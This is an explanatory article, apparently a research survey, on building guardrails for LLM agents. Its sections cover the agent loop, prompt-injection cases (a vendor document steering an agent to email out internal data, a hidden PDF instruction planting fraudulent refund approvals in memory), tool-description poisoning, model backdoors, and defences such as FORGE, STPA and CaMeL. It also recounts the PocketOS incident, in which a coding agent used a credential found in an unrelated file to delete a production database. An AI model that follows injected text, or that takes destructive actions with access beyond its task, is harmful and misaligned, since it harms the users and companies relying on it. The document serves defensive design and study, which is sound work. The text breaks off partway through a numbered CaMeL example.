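# Designing safety guardrails together with memory, tools and orchestration in LLM agents

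## How an LLM agent is built and where its guardrails sit

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. For example, an agent can check a calendar, move a meeting and email the people involved, whereas a chatbot can draft a message about the change. Coding agents such as Cursor and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, and web agents click through sites on a user's behalf. The software around the model, known as the harness, builds the text the model reads, gives it access to tools, keeps memory and runs the control loop.

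A guardrail is any control that limits what an agent reads, stores, decides or does. Developers can train it into the model, write it in a prompt or enforce it in code. Other parts of the agent often determine whether it works. A filter on incoming email does nothing about a malicious instruction that the harness has already saved to memory, and an approval prompt on a "delete file" tool does little if the agent can also delete files from a command line.

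### The agent loop

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers on agent security, describes agents as hybrid software that combines conventional code with one or more LLMs, a memory, a set of tools and an outside environment on which the tools act. These parts work together in a loop. In an example from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor and email the summary back.

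1. The harness builds a context. This is one body of text that holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, anything retrieved from memory, and a description of each available tool.
2. The model reads the context and generates text. Part of that text may be a tool call: a request to run a named function with particular arguments, in this case to read the vendor's file.
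3. The harness runs the function. Up to this point nothing outside the model has changed.
4. The harness adds the result to the context. It may also write something to memory.
5. The model reads the longer context and proposes another call, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops the run.

Memory is text or data that the harness stores and puts back into the context later, in the same session or another. Many agents retrieve it by similarity of meaning rather than by exact query, so it can be hard to predict which stored items will appear with a given request. Orchestration is the part of the harness that decides which models, tools or sub-agents run next, whether they run in parallel or in sequence, and when a run pauses or stops. In a simple agent, a single LLM both plans and acts. Larger systems give those jobs to separate models or have several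 agents pass messages to one another.

In ordinary software, programmers fix the sequence of operations ahead of time. An agent's sequence depends largely on what the model reads, so any text it reads can change what the agent does. In the example of Palumbo and colleagues, the vendor's document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. At step 4, that instruction enters the same context as the user's request. If the model follows it, the agent opens a sensitive internal file and then proposes an email to the attacker. This is prompt injection, an attack that redirects an agent through instructions hidden in content it reads as data.

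Malicious text can reach an agent through more than documents. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the literature by the boundary at which separation first breaks down: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, one agent and another, or the whole system and its environment. The paper notes that tool descriptions enter the context at step 1, before the agent has called any tool, so a malicious description can steer which tool the model picks. Once injected text reaches memory, it can outlast the session in which it arrived.

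### What each kind of guardrail has to go on

Guardrails added through training apply wherever the model generates text. Developers can fine-tune a model to refuse certain requests, or to give the system prompt priority over text that arrives later. The trained model can use the entire context and needs no list of tools. However, it has no access to facts outside the context, such as what a password really unlocks, and training makes bad calls less likely without ruling them out. Kim and colleagues add that researchers have mostly tested this hardening on simple combinations of a system prompt, a user prompt and a tool result. The hardening does not address cases such as a malicious tool result that overrides the result of another tool.

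Instructions in the prompt are even easier to add, since anyone can write "never reveal confidential information" into a context. Palumbo and colleagues call this a best-effort heuristic, with no guarantee that the agent will comply. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026), a blog post about building a personal assistant, attributes the problem to the control and the actor being in the same place. Lambert also points out that instructions may not last, because the harness may compress a conversation that outgrows the context, and a rule from the beginning can get lost.

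Input filters inspect text before the model reads it, and output filters inspect the text the model produces. An input filter can examine the vendor's document, but it does so before anyone knows what the agent will go on to do. An output filter that examines only the final answer is too late to stop an email the agent sent halfway through the run.

A check on tool calls sits between steps 2 and 3, where it has the exact function and arguments and can still stop the action, but it often lacks the history behind the call. For example, sending an email to an outside address is harmless if the body draws on a public document, but it is a leak if the body draws on a confidential file and the idea of sending it came from a stranger's text. The call may look identical in both cases, so some checks also read the conversation so far. Jing and colleagues stress that a series of calls can be unsafe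 as a whole even when each would pass inspection alone. Monitoring can detect such patterns because it examines records across many steps or many agents. But Kim and colleagues note that harmful behaviour is hard to tell from benign because agents behave differently from run to run.

Permissions and sandboxes take effect where the action happens. A permission determines what an account or key may do, and a sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. Neither has to interpret language, so no wording can change what they allow. For the same reason, they don't take an action's purpose into account. Forbidding all external email would stop the leak in the example, but it would also stop every legitimate message to a customer. If a key permits deletion, a mistaken deletion goes through just like an intended one.

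Human approval leaves the decision to the user, the only one who knows what they wanted. Coding agents typically ask before running terminal commands, touching files outside the project or deleting things. However, the user has to decide based only on what the alert shows. Kim and colleagues report that frequent prompts wear people down, and that users without a security background may approve risky actions blindly or be alarmed by harmless ones. The usual remedy is an "allow always" option, which reduces the number of prompts by removing the check.

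Lambert's assistant needs the user's approval for every write call. A flag from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, marks tools that are read-only, and the harness treats any tool without the flag as one that writes. The harness holds each write call and shows it to the user. If the user approves, it issues a token that is valid only for that exact call and for at most ten minutes. To reduce the number of prompts, the app can present up to six similar calls together. Lambert accepted that neither the assistant nor its sub-agents can write anything in the background. The scheme also depends on the flags being accurate, which is a fair assumption when the same person wrote all the tools and a weaker one when strangers wrote them.

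### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token (a string of characters that works as a key) in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, to delete a storage volume that held live customer data. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups.

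The content of the agent's instructions is less certain than the headlines suggested. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it generated a list of rules it had broken, which Crane presents as a confession. Futurism judged the account not wholly reliable because it leans heavily on the agent's own diagnosis, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* likewise cautions that such systems produce text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation. The generated text does quote one safety rule, and Crane confirms that the rules it refers to are consistent with Cursor's documented prompt and the project's own settings. The quoted rule forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. A sensible reader would extend it to deleting a cloud volume, which is what the agent did, but the wording does not strictly cover that because git is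 a version-control program.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to Railway's whole programming interface (API), including the ability to delete a production database. Crane maintains that Railway offered no way to narrow a token's access, so every token effectively had full access. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disagrees, saying that Railway did offer tokens limited to a workspace or a single project, but this one had access to the full account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work needed.

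The provider, Railway, gave people 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made from its dashboard, but the same deletion sent through its API took effect at once, with no confirmation and no undo. Railway had also built routes specifically for agents, including a server with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and an assistant that holds destructive changes for review. The Cursor agent used neither and instead ran a general-purpose command that sends web requests.

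Railway recovered the data, as Crane said in a 27 April post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Crane had earlier believed that the newest usable backup was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate off-site copies. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions too.

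A token limited to domain settings would have stopped this deletion whatever the model generated, and a delay on the API would have reduced it to a nuisance. It is less clear that requiring approval would have worked. Lambert thinks a gate like the one in the assistant would have prevented both this deletion and an incident two months earlier, in which an OpenClaw agent began mass-deleting its user's email. For PocketOS, that holds only if the gate covers the command line as well as tools with "delete" in their names, as it would under Lambert's default. Even then, a coding agent runs shell commands all day, and a developer would have had to notice the dangerous one among them. Crane quotes Cursor's claim that its guardrails can stop destructive shell commands but does not say which approval settings were on.

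### Principles from computer security

Computer scientists worked out most of the vocabulary for such failures half a century ago, for machines that many users shared. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, including least privilege, the rule that every program and every user should hold only the permissions the job requires. The PocketOS token clearly broke this rule. The paper also recommends fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system should refuse access unless some rule grants it. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to cause a refusal, which somebody reports, whereas a mistake in a rule that denies access lets through something it should not, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Lambert's treatment of unflagged tools follows the same logic.

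The reference monitor is older by three years. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, proposed that a system should validate every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that does the validating has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
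- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time, and the result shows why they belong together. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a device, the program had to go through the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor could not serve as the reference monitor either, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify. An LLM judge, a language model asked to rule on whether an action or text is safe, also fails the requirement of being small enough to verify. It may catch a good deal, but it cannot be a reference monitor in Anderson's sense because nobody can analyse it completely.

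The second requirement is what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation. The system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. For agents, this means that every action able to cause an effect must pass through the control. It makes sense to assess mediation separately for each control. Railway's API checked the PocketOS token, which was valid, but the 48-hour delay lacked complete mediation because deletion could bypass it.

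Permissions control who may open a file, but they do little to control where its contents go afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder called this further control "putting strings on information" and mentioned an early system, ADEPT, that labelled each output file with the highest classification of anything that went into it. The modern form is information flow control, which labels data by source or sensitivity and enforces rules on where labelled data may go. It relies on provenance, a record of where a piece of content came from and what influenced it.

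Palumbo and colleagues apply the idea to the vendor's document. Their system, FORGE, records each message, tool call and result as an event, along with which earlier events may have influenced it. Two labels spread through that record. An event *e* is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event; it carries a secret if it is sensitive input, or if it depends on an event that does. The policy is then a single rule:

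Deny(*a*) if ExternalSend(*a*) and Tainted(*a*) and HasSecret(*a*).

The attempted email is tainted because it depends on the vendor's document, and it carries a secret because it depends on the internal file. It is also going to an outside address, so FORGE blocks it. No component has to recognise the planted line as an attack. A summary based only on the vendor's document is tainted but carries no secret, so the rule allows it.

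The guarantee holds only if the harness intercepts each action before it takes effect and records the dependencies faithfully. Palumbo and colleagues also exclude policies that would let an agent alter the monitor itself, which matches Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof. Tracking dependencies also makes the agent less useful. A harness usually cannot determine which sentence in a long context influenced the model, so a cautious harness treats the whole context as an influence. Kim and colleagues call the result label creep, in which labels spread until the agent can do hardly anything, unless someone writes safe rules for removing them.

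Defence in depth means using several controls at different points, so that one can stop what another misses. Its value depends on how often the layers fail on the same cases, which has to be measured. One layer can also make another less effective. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a sanitiser that strips suspicious text from the context also removes safety instructions that a later guardrail relies on. They conclude that layered defences need to be designed together across the whole agent.

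### Joint design, retrofit and coverage

Joint design means choosing guardrails together with the memory, tools, orchestration and model that they constrain. A retrofit adds a guardrail to an agent whose other parts are already fixed. Lambert's approval gate is a small example of joint design, because the decision to hold every write for approval also determined what sub-agents could do and how scheduled jobs would run. Information flow control is difficult to retrofit onto a harness that doesn't record where data came from, because its rules depend on that information.

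Anderson argued that unless designers build security into a system from the start, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". The reasoning is that developers who add protections case by case have no way to determine which parts of the system need a control, or whether all of those parts have one.

An agent's guardrail coverage is the set of routes to an effect, and of identified hazards, that at least one control checks. This differs from the number of guardrails the agent has. Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents and found some form of output guardrail and monitoring in all of them. The three coding agents (Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) also ask for human approval, while the three web agents (Browser Use, Nanobrowser and Skyvern) do not. None of the six uses information flow control. This inventory shows which kinds of protection developers use, but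 not whether a given action can bypass them. PocketOS, for example, had rules in the prompt, an access token and an undo feature, all of which left the same route open.

Anderson's pessimism may be too sweeping for agents. Railway's extension of the 48-hour delay to its API was a useful retrofit, probably because Railway controlled the point where deletion requests arrive. PocketOS did not control that point, and rewriting its prompt would not have given it any control over what Railway did with a valid token.

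### Attack success rate and utility

Most experiments on agent guardrails measure attack success rate, the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker achieves their goal, and utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes with the guardrails on. Neither means much alone, because a guardrail that refuses every tool call reduces the attack success rate to zero but also eliminates most of the utility. On the AgentDojo test suite, Palumbo and colleagues found that FORGE kept substantially more utility than existing information flow control, while the two had the same attack success rates to within the variation between runs.

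AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, tests an agent on 97 user tasks in simulated settings such as an office workspace, a bank and a travel service. It plants an attacker's instructions in the data that the tools return, giving 629 security test cases. Ordinary code then checks the simulated environment to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

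Agent-SafetyBench, also published in 2024 by Zhexin Zhang and colleagues, covers a wider range of harm, including cases where the agent is careless and there is no attacker. It has 2,000 test cases in 349 simulated environments, and an LLM judges whether the agent behaved safely. None of the 16 agents in the original evaluation scored above 60%.

Both suites can reveal weaknesses, but a good score on either is harder to interpret. Anderson described the same problem with "tiger teams", the hired experts who tried to break into computers in the early 1970s. If a team found nothing, one could conclude only that the system's security was unknown.

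## Deriving guardrails from a hazard analysis

Hazard analysis helps a developer identify which actions need a guardrail, which a test suite doesn't do. The developer lists unacceptable outcomes, works back to the actions that could cause them, and writes rules against those actions. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this for agents with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers already use in aviation and on self-driving vehicles.

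The paper's example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. It has one tool that lists all events with their details, one that changes an event, and one that sends email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent emails colleagues a notice that reveals details of the appointment. There is no attacker, and all three tools work as designed.

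### The steps of STPA

Older forms of hazard analysis mostly look for components that might fail. STPA also covers accidents in which every component meets its specification but the combination is dangerous. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected those signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them, so the software treated them as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

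The analysis begins with the losses stakeholders would find unacceptable, such as the loss of a life, a vehicle or the secrecy of sensitive information. The next step is to identify hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. For example, the operators of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint. If the hazard is that an outgoing email contains details its recipient has no right to see, the constraint is that no outgoing email may contain such details. Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the list of hazards should define that word.

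The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram that shows the controllers, the commands they give (control actions), the processes they control, and the feedback they receive. Each controller also has a process model, its representation of the state of whatever it controls. In the calendar example, the user controls the agent, and the agent controls the calendar and the mail service, with tool calls as its control actions and tool results as its feedback. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram can itself expose a flaw, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to choose safely. The calendar agent seems to have this flaw because it receives the title of every event but no reliable information about who may see it.

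Next, the analyst considers how each control action could be unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four types of unsafe control action. The table below gives an example of each for the calendar agent.

| Type of unsafe control action | Illustration |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | The agent moves a meeting and emails nobody |
| The controller gives an unsafe command | The agent emails a colleague the title of a medical appointment |
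| The controller gives a command too early or too late | The agent announces a new time before the calendar has accepted it |
| A command stops too soon or continues too long | The agent emails two of five attendees and ends the run |

The last type, an action stopped too soon or applied too long, fits braking better than a tool call. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) limits it to continuous actions. Sending a single email has no duration, so the nearest equivalent for an agent is a series of emails left unfinished.

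A full entry includes the controller, the type, the action, the context and the linked hazard. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) gives the example of a car's computer that commands a shift to park while the car is moving. The context is essential because the same command is harmless in a stationary car. Sending an email is also hazardous only in some contexts, so a rule that checks only the tool's name cannot express the hazard.

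In the last step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. The cause could be incorrect feedback, a design error or a wrong process model. For the calendar agent, one scenario might be a planted instruction in an event description, and another might be an ordinary mistake by the model. Both lead to the same unsafe email, so one constraint on the email can cover both.

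### From a hazard to a rule on data

Doshi and colleagues adapt and shorten these steps. They identify the stakeholders, list what each one values, and invert each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely communication, so another loss is a delay in hearing about changes. They then go straight from losses to the behaviour that could cause them, without a control diagram or a table of unsafe control actions. They derive two requirements: notification emails must contain only essential details, and the agent must promptly notify the other attendees whenever it changes an event.

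A program cannot check words like "essential" and "promptly", so the paper turns each requirement into a more exact specification:

- **Privacy rule:** The details of an event are private to anyone not attending it. Information derived from private information is at least as private. No email may include data that is private to its recipient, although the user can confirm how data should be labelled.
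- **Notification rule:** After every change to an event, the agent's next step must be to send one email to each attendee.

The privacy rule is a case of information flow control. Suppose the tool that lists events labels the medical appointment as private to the user. The agent then drafts an email to a colleague, Bob, explaining why their meeting has moved. The explanation derives from the appointment, so it inherits the label. Bob is not an attendee of the appointment, so a policy engine outside the model blocks the email or asks the user about it. The engine checks the label and doesn't have to judge whether the wording is sensitive, as an LLM judge would. Doshi and colleagues point out that an LLM judge could fail to infer the sensitivity from the appointment's title.

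Developers can put each flow of data or sequence of calls into one of four tiers. A blocklist forbids it, a "mustlist" requires it, an allowlist permits it without asking, and a confirmation tier lets the user decide. The aim is to interrupt the user only when a decision could lead to a loss.

Enforcing one rule can block what another requires. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could block all email once the agent has listed the user's events. However, the agent presumably has to list events to find a conflict, so this policy would also block the notices that the notification rule requires. They also describe hiding unrelated events from the context before the agent writes the email. That needs a harness that can build a separate context for one step, so it is an orchestration decision as much as a privacy one. CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted content away from planning,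 depends on a similar separation.

The notification rule raises a different problem. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that a gate that allows or blocks each action before it happens can enforce only "safety properties" without interfering with compliant behaviour. A safety property is a rule whose violation, if it occurs, is certain after a finite number of actions. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because the confirmation could always still come. By the time there was reason to suspect a violation, the payment would be irreversible, and blocking payments in advance would stop agents that were going to confirm them.

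Doshi and colleagues' notification rule is easier to enforce because it specifies the next step. A gate can block every other call until the emails have gone out, but it cannot make the model write them. To guarantee notification, the harness would have to send the notices itself or hold the calendar change until they were ready.

Both rules also depend on accurate information about tools and data. MCP currently offers only optional hints, so Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool to declare what it can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. A policy could then block confidential data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world, and ask the user when a label is "unsure". They think that developers can probably trust such labels on in-house tools, but that an open market would need something like certification.

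The guarantee depends on the labels being correct. Ray classes "contains personal information" as a question that only a fallible judge can answer. For such questions, if the stream of proposed actions is fixed, there is a minimum rate of false blocks at any given miss rate, and no combination of judges using the same information can lower it. The calendar agent's privacy rule partly avoids this problem because it defines privacy by the attendee list, which a program can look up.

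Doshi and colleagues tested these ideas on a formal model written in Alloy, a logic-based language whose analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. The analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the model had no policies, but found none once the policies were added. In the model, the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants under those policies. Doshi and colleagues did not test a running agent. They left for future work the engine that would intercept real tool calls, and tests of how well the process covers risky interactions and how often it interrupts users. The model also takes the labels as given, so it leaves label creep unsolved.

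### Hazards outside the control structure

STPA examines only the control actions in the diagram, so it can't produce a rule against an action that nobody included. The PocketOS deletion would have been easy to miss. An analyst who drew that agent's control structure from its intended work would probably have included editing code and running commands in a staging environment. The agent instead reached the production database through a general-purpose web request, using a stray token.

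The analyst could instead have drawn the command line as a path to any address on the internet. That would have revealed the hazard, but also very many others, since a command line can do almost anything. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a narrow task because they think general-purpose agents have too wide a scope for precise safety requirements. This is a serious restriction, since coding agents are among the most widely used.

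Leveson and Thomas allow for an incomplete control structure at the start. The analysis can reveal missing feedback or controls, and the analyst then refines the diagram. They also report that, in comparisons, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, plus many that those methods missed. Leveson developed STPA, so this is not a neutral assessment, but the method has a track record outside AI.

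Automation helps with only part of the problem. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents an LLM tool that carries out STPA. Ordinary code creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The LLM must either fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it cannot skip a combination. However, an LLM also writes the list of controllers and actions, so if it leaves out a controller, the code creates no entries for that controller.

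The tool's results also depend on which models run it. When Tetteh and colleagues ran it on its own design, a pair of Claude models recovered 18 of the 21 principles meant to govern its analyses, while a weaker pair recovered 12.

### Which requirements code can enforce

Several of the same researchers then studied what share of requirements rule-based guardrails can enforce in practice. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call these symbolic guardrails, meaning checks that follow fixed logic in program code, with no LLM to interpret the situation. To measure that share, they first needed written requirements, which turned out to be scarce.

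Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. In 49 of them, the agent received no safety or security policy. In AgentHarm, for instance, the agent is expected to refuse to help forge a passport but is never told that safety comes before obedience. Another 19 gave only broad goals, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", with no definition of unsafe. This is the circular wording that Leveson and Thomas warn about. Five benchmarks could not be classified, and only seven had rules precise enough to verify. Five of those seven had rules for the agent as a whole, and in each case the agent had a narrow job.

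Hong and colleagues tried to reconstruct the missing rules from the benchmarks' expected answers, but gave up because some of those answers were inconsistent. In CRMArenaPro, a benchmark for business agents, one task expects the agent to refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a sales lead is qualified, while another expects it to answer an almost identical question.

The study used three sets of requirements, one for each benchmark. τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, and CAR-bench, which tests an in-car voice assistant, came with written policies. MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records, had none, so GPT-5.2 wrote 50 requirements from a description of the assistant and its tools, and an automated STPA tool added 38 more.

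An exhaustive method may produce more requirements than anyone has time to read. The STPA tool produced 5,138 candidates. Hong and colleagues took a random 4% of these, had an LLM merge them into 77, sampled 20 of the 77, split those into single rules, and removed duplicates, which left 38. This was reasonable for a study of enforceability, but it would be inadequate for a deployed agent, because the thousands of discarded candidates could include an important hazard.

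Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 statements that were requirements on the agent. The share was 42 of 51 for τ²-Bench, 17 of 18 for CAR-bench and 34 of 57 for MedAgentBench. Most of the 93 needed only a check on a tool call's arguments, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. These checks, fixed output formats, compulsory confirmations and response templates together covered 88 of the 93. The other five, all from MedAgentBench, needed information flow control or rules on the order of calls.

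Agents may need information flow control more often than these policies suggest. Many of the policies are business rules about a single action, whereas the calendar leak arose from a combination of tools. People who write policies may well overlook such combinations, which is the main reason to do a hazard analysis.

Four kinds of requirement resisted enforcement:

- **Persona and style:** A medical assistant should stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgements.
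- **No fabrication:** An airline agent should give only information that came from the user or its tools.
- **Procedure in conversation:** The agent should collect the user's details before asking about the trip.
- **Common sense:** The agent should not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it, which leaves open what counts as asking.

Developers can sometimes rewrite a requirement so that code can enforce it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the user's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". This is easy to check, but it would also block compensation for a customer who asks for "some money back". Developers could make the booking procedure enforceable by splitting it into stages, each with its own sub-agent, but the safety rule would then determine the agent's orchestration. For requirements that can't be rewritten to be enforceable, Hong and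 colleagues recommend LLM judges, which leave some residual risk.

### The effect on utility

Hong and colleagues also ran agents on the three benchmarks with and without the guardrails. The system prompt contained the full policy in every run, so the comparison measures the effect of enforcing the policy beyond stating it in the prompt. The final column gives the p-value for the change in task success, which is roughly the chance of a difference at least that large if the guardrails had no effect.

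| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, without guardrails | Task success without guardrails | Task success with guardrails | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |

With the guardrails on, the violation rate was zero in every case, but this was guaranteed because the same code blocked and counted violations. The rate also doesn't measure compliance with requirements that code cannot enforce. The informative result is that task success rose in all four comparisons, although the τ²-Bench increases could easily be chance because that benchmark had only 50 tasks. The results are good evidence against a large drop in task success and weaker evidence for a general gain.

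Hong and colleagues suggest that guardrails can help because a blocked call returns an error message with the reason, so the agent can try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result. A later experiment in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It tested a different rule-based guardrail on τ²-Bench with five Qwen models. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the guardrail and none with it, and task success did not change significantly. For four of the five models, success was higher when the guardrail returned feedback than when it only refused. So the utility of a guardrail depends partly on the feedback the harness returns to the model after a block.

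The violation rate also depends on the tools. MedAgentBench originally gave the agent two generic tools for sending web requests, and 39% of tasks had a violation. When Hong and colleagues replaced these with eight specific tools, the rate fell to 23% before they added any guardrails. But task success also fell, from 64% to 59%. Adding guardrails raised task success to 67%, which is significantly higher than the 59% without them but not significantly higher than the 64% with the original two tools (p = 0.27). Part of the apparent gain in task success therefore comes from the choice of baseline.

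The guardrails also required changes to the tools. The tool for cancelling a ticket took only a ticket number, but checking that the customer owns the ticket also requires the customer's identity. Hong and colleagues had to add such parameters to 6 of 16 airline tools and 6 of 8 medical tools. They did not enforce ten of the medical requirements they had classed as enforceable, because writing the checks required clinical knowledge they lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

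The two τ²-Bench results suggest that stronger models violate fewer rules, and models have improved since GPT-5. But in a further 50 tasks where a simulated user tried to manipulate the medical assistant, GPT-5 with the eight specific tools broke an enforceable rule in 62%. Even if violation rates fall further, a company that cannot tolerate a single such error needs a check that works however the model behaves.

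### A map of published defences

While a hazard analysis looks for gaps in one agent, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) looks for gaps in the research literature, across 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026. The survey divides an agent into seven layers and sorts attacks by the time between planting an attack and the harm it causes.

The shortest time scale is a single call to the model, and the next is a single session. Cross-session attacks place something in memory that takes effect in a later session. The longest time scale covers dormant attacks, such as a backdoor in the model's weights that stays inactive until triggered, and gradual drift, in which behaviour worsens with no single cause.

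Chu sorts defences into 15 classes and places them on the same grid. Each number below is the count of classes that are said to cover that combination.

| Layer | One model call | One session | Across sessions | Dormant or gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning and planning | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Memory | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tool use | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Coordination between agents | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
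| Supply chain (installed tools, packages and models) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance (logs and accountability) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Seven of the 28 cells contain no defence. Three of them cover attacks on the underlying model that unfold over a session, carry over between sessions, or are dormant or gradual. Two cover dormant or gradual attacks, one on tool use and the other on coordination between agents. The last two cover cross-session attacks and dormant or gradual attacks on the supply chain.

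According to Chu, three of the empty cells contain documented attacks: the two for tool use and coordination, and the one for cross-session attacks on the supply chain. This is probably an undercount, because the survey's own tally has at least one paper in six of the seven cells. The survey also describes backdoors in model weights as a systematic class of threat, and these backdoors belong in the dormant cell for the underlying model.

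Some of the gaps may come from the way Chu sorted the papers. For example, safety training counts only as a defence within a single model call, although a trained model keeps its training for the whole session. Chu did all the coding alone and does not claim that any count is accurate to better than plus or minus one. Many cells in the grid hold a 0 or a 1, so an error of one could change which cells are empty. The corpus also leaves out most unpublished defences that companies use.

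The filled cells are even harder to interpret, because the map records what each defence is claimed to cover, not how well it works. The only defence against cross-session attacks on tool use is human approval, which Chu says scales poorly. One of the supply-chain defences is an inventory of an agent's models, prompts and tools, which has no prototype or agreed standard. The map shows two defences against dormant or gradual attacks at the governance layer, but Chu lists the absence of any such defence as a research gap. Nobody has measured most of the claims in the two right-hand columns, since none of the ten benchmarks Chu reviewed tests attacks on those time scales.

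Even accurate counts would not show whether an agent has another route around a control, or how often two controls in the same cell miss the same attack. The map can also make an agent look more exposed than it is. Chu argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack at another, but the proof applies only to attacks that leave no trace in anything the control reads.

Many attacks do leave such a trace. In one of the survey's illustrations, a customer sends a help-desk agent a PDF with hidden text, and the agent stores an instruction to approve that customer's refunds above $500 without verification. Six weeks later, it approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The attack starts in memory and neither session's log looks unusual, but it ends in a tool call. A rule requiring a person to approve every refund above $500 would have stopped it, provided the agent had no other way to pay.

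## CaMeL and Chrome: keeping untrusted content away from planning

The refund rule would stop a hijacked agent at its last step. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that also checks every tool call. Its main protection comes earlier, because the model that decides what the agent will do never reads untrusted text. Google borrows part of this idea for an agent in Chrome that has to read web pages to plan.

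Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces CaMeL back to his Dual LLM pattern of 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model takes the user's request and has access to tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named placeholders, which the privileged model can use but cannot read.

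### Tracing one task

Willison reproduces the CaMeL paper's main example. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's email address. In an ordinary agent loop, an injection in the notes could change what the agent sends and where. CaMeL splits the work up:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the two details, fetches the document and emails it.
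2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, starts to run the program. It fetches the notes and stores them in a variable, with tags that record where they came from and who may read them.
3. For each detail, the program calls the quarantined model. That model reads the notes and has to answer in a set format, such as a single email address. The interpreter carries the tags of the notes over to the answer.
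4. The interpreter fetches the document with the extracted name.
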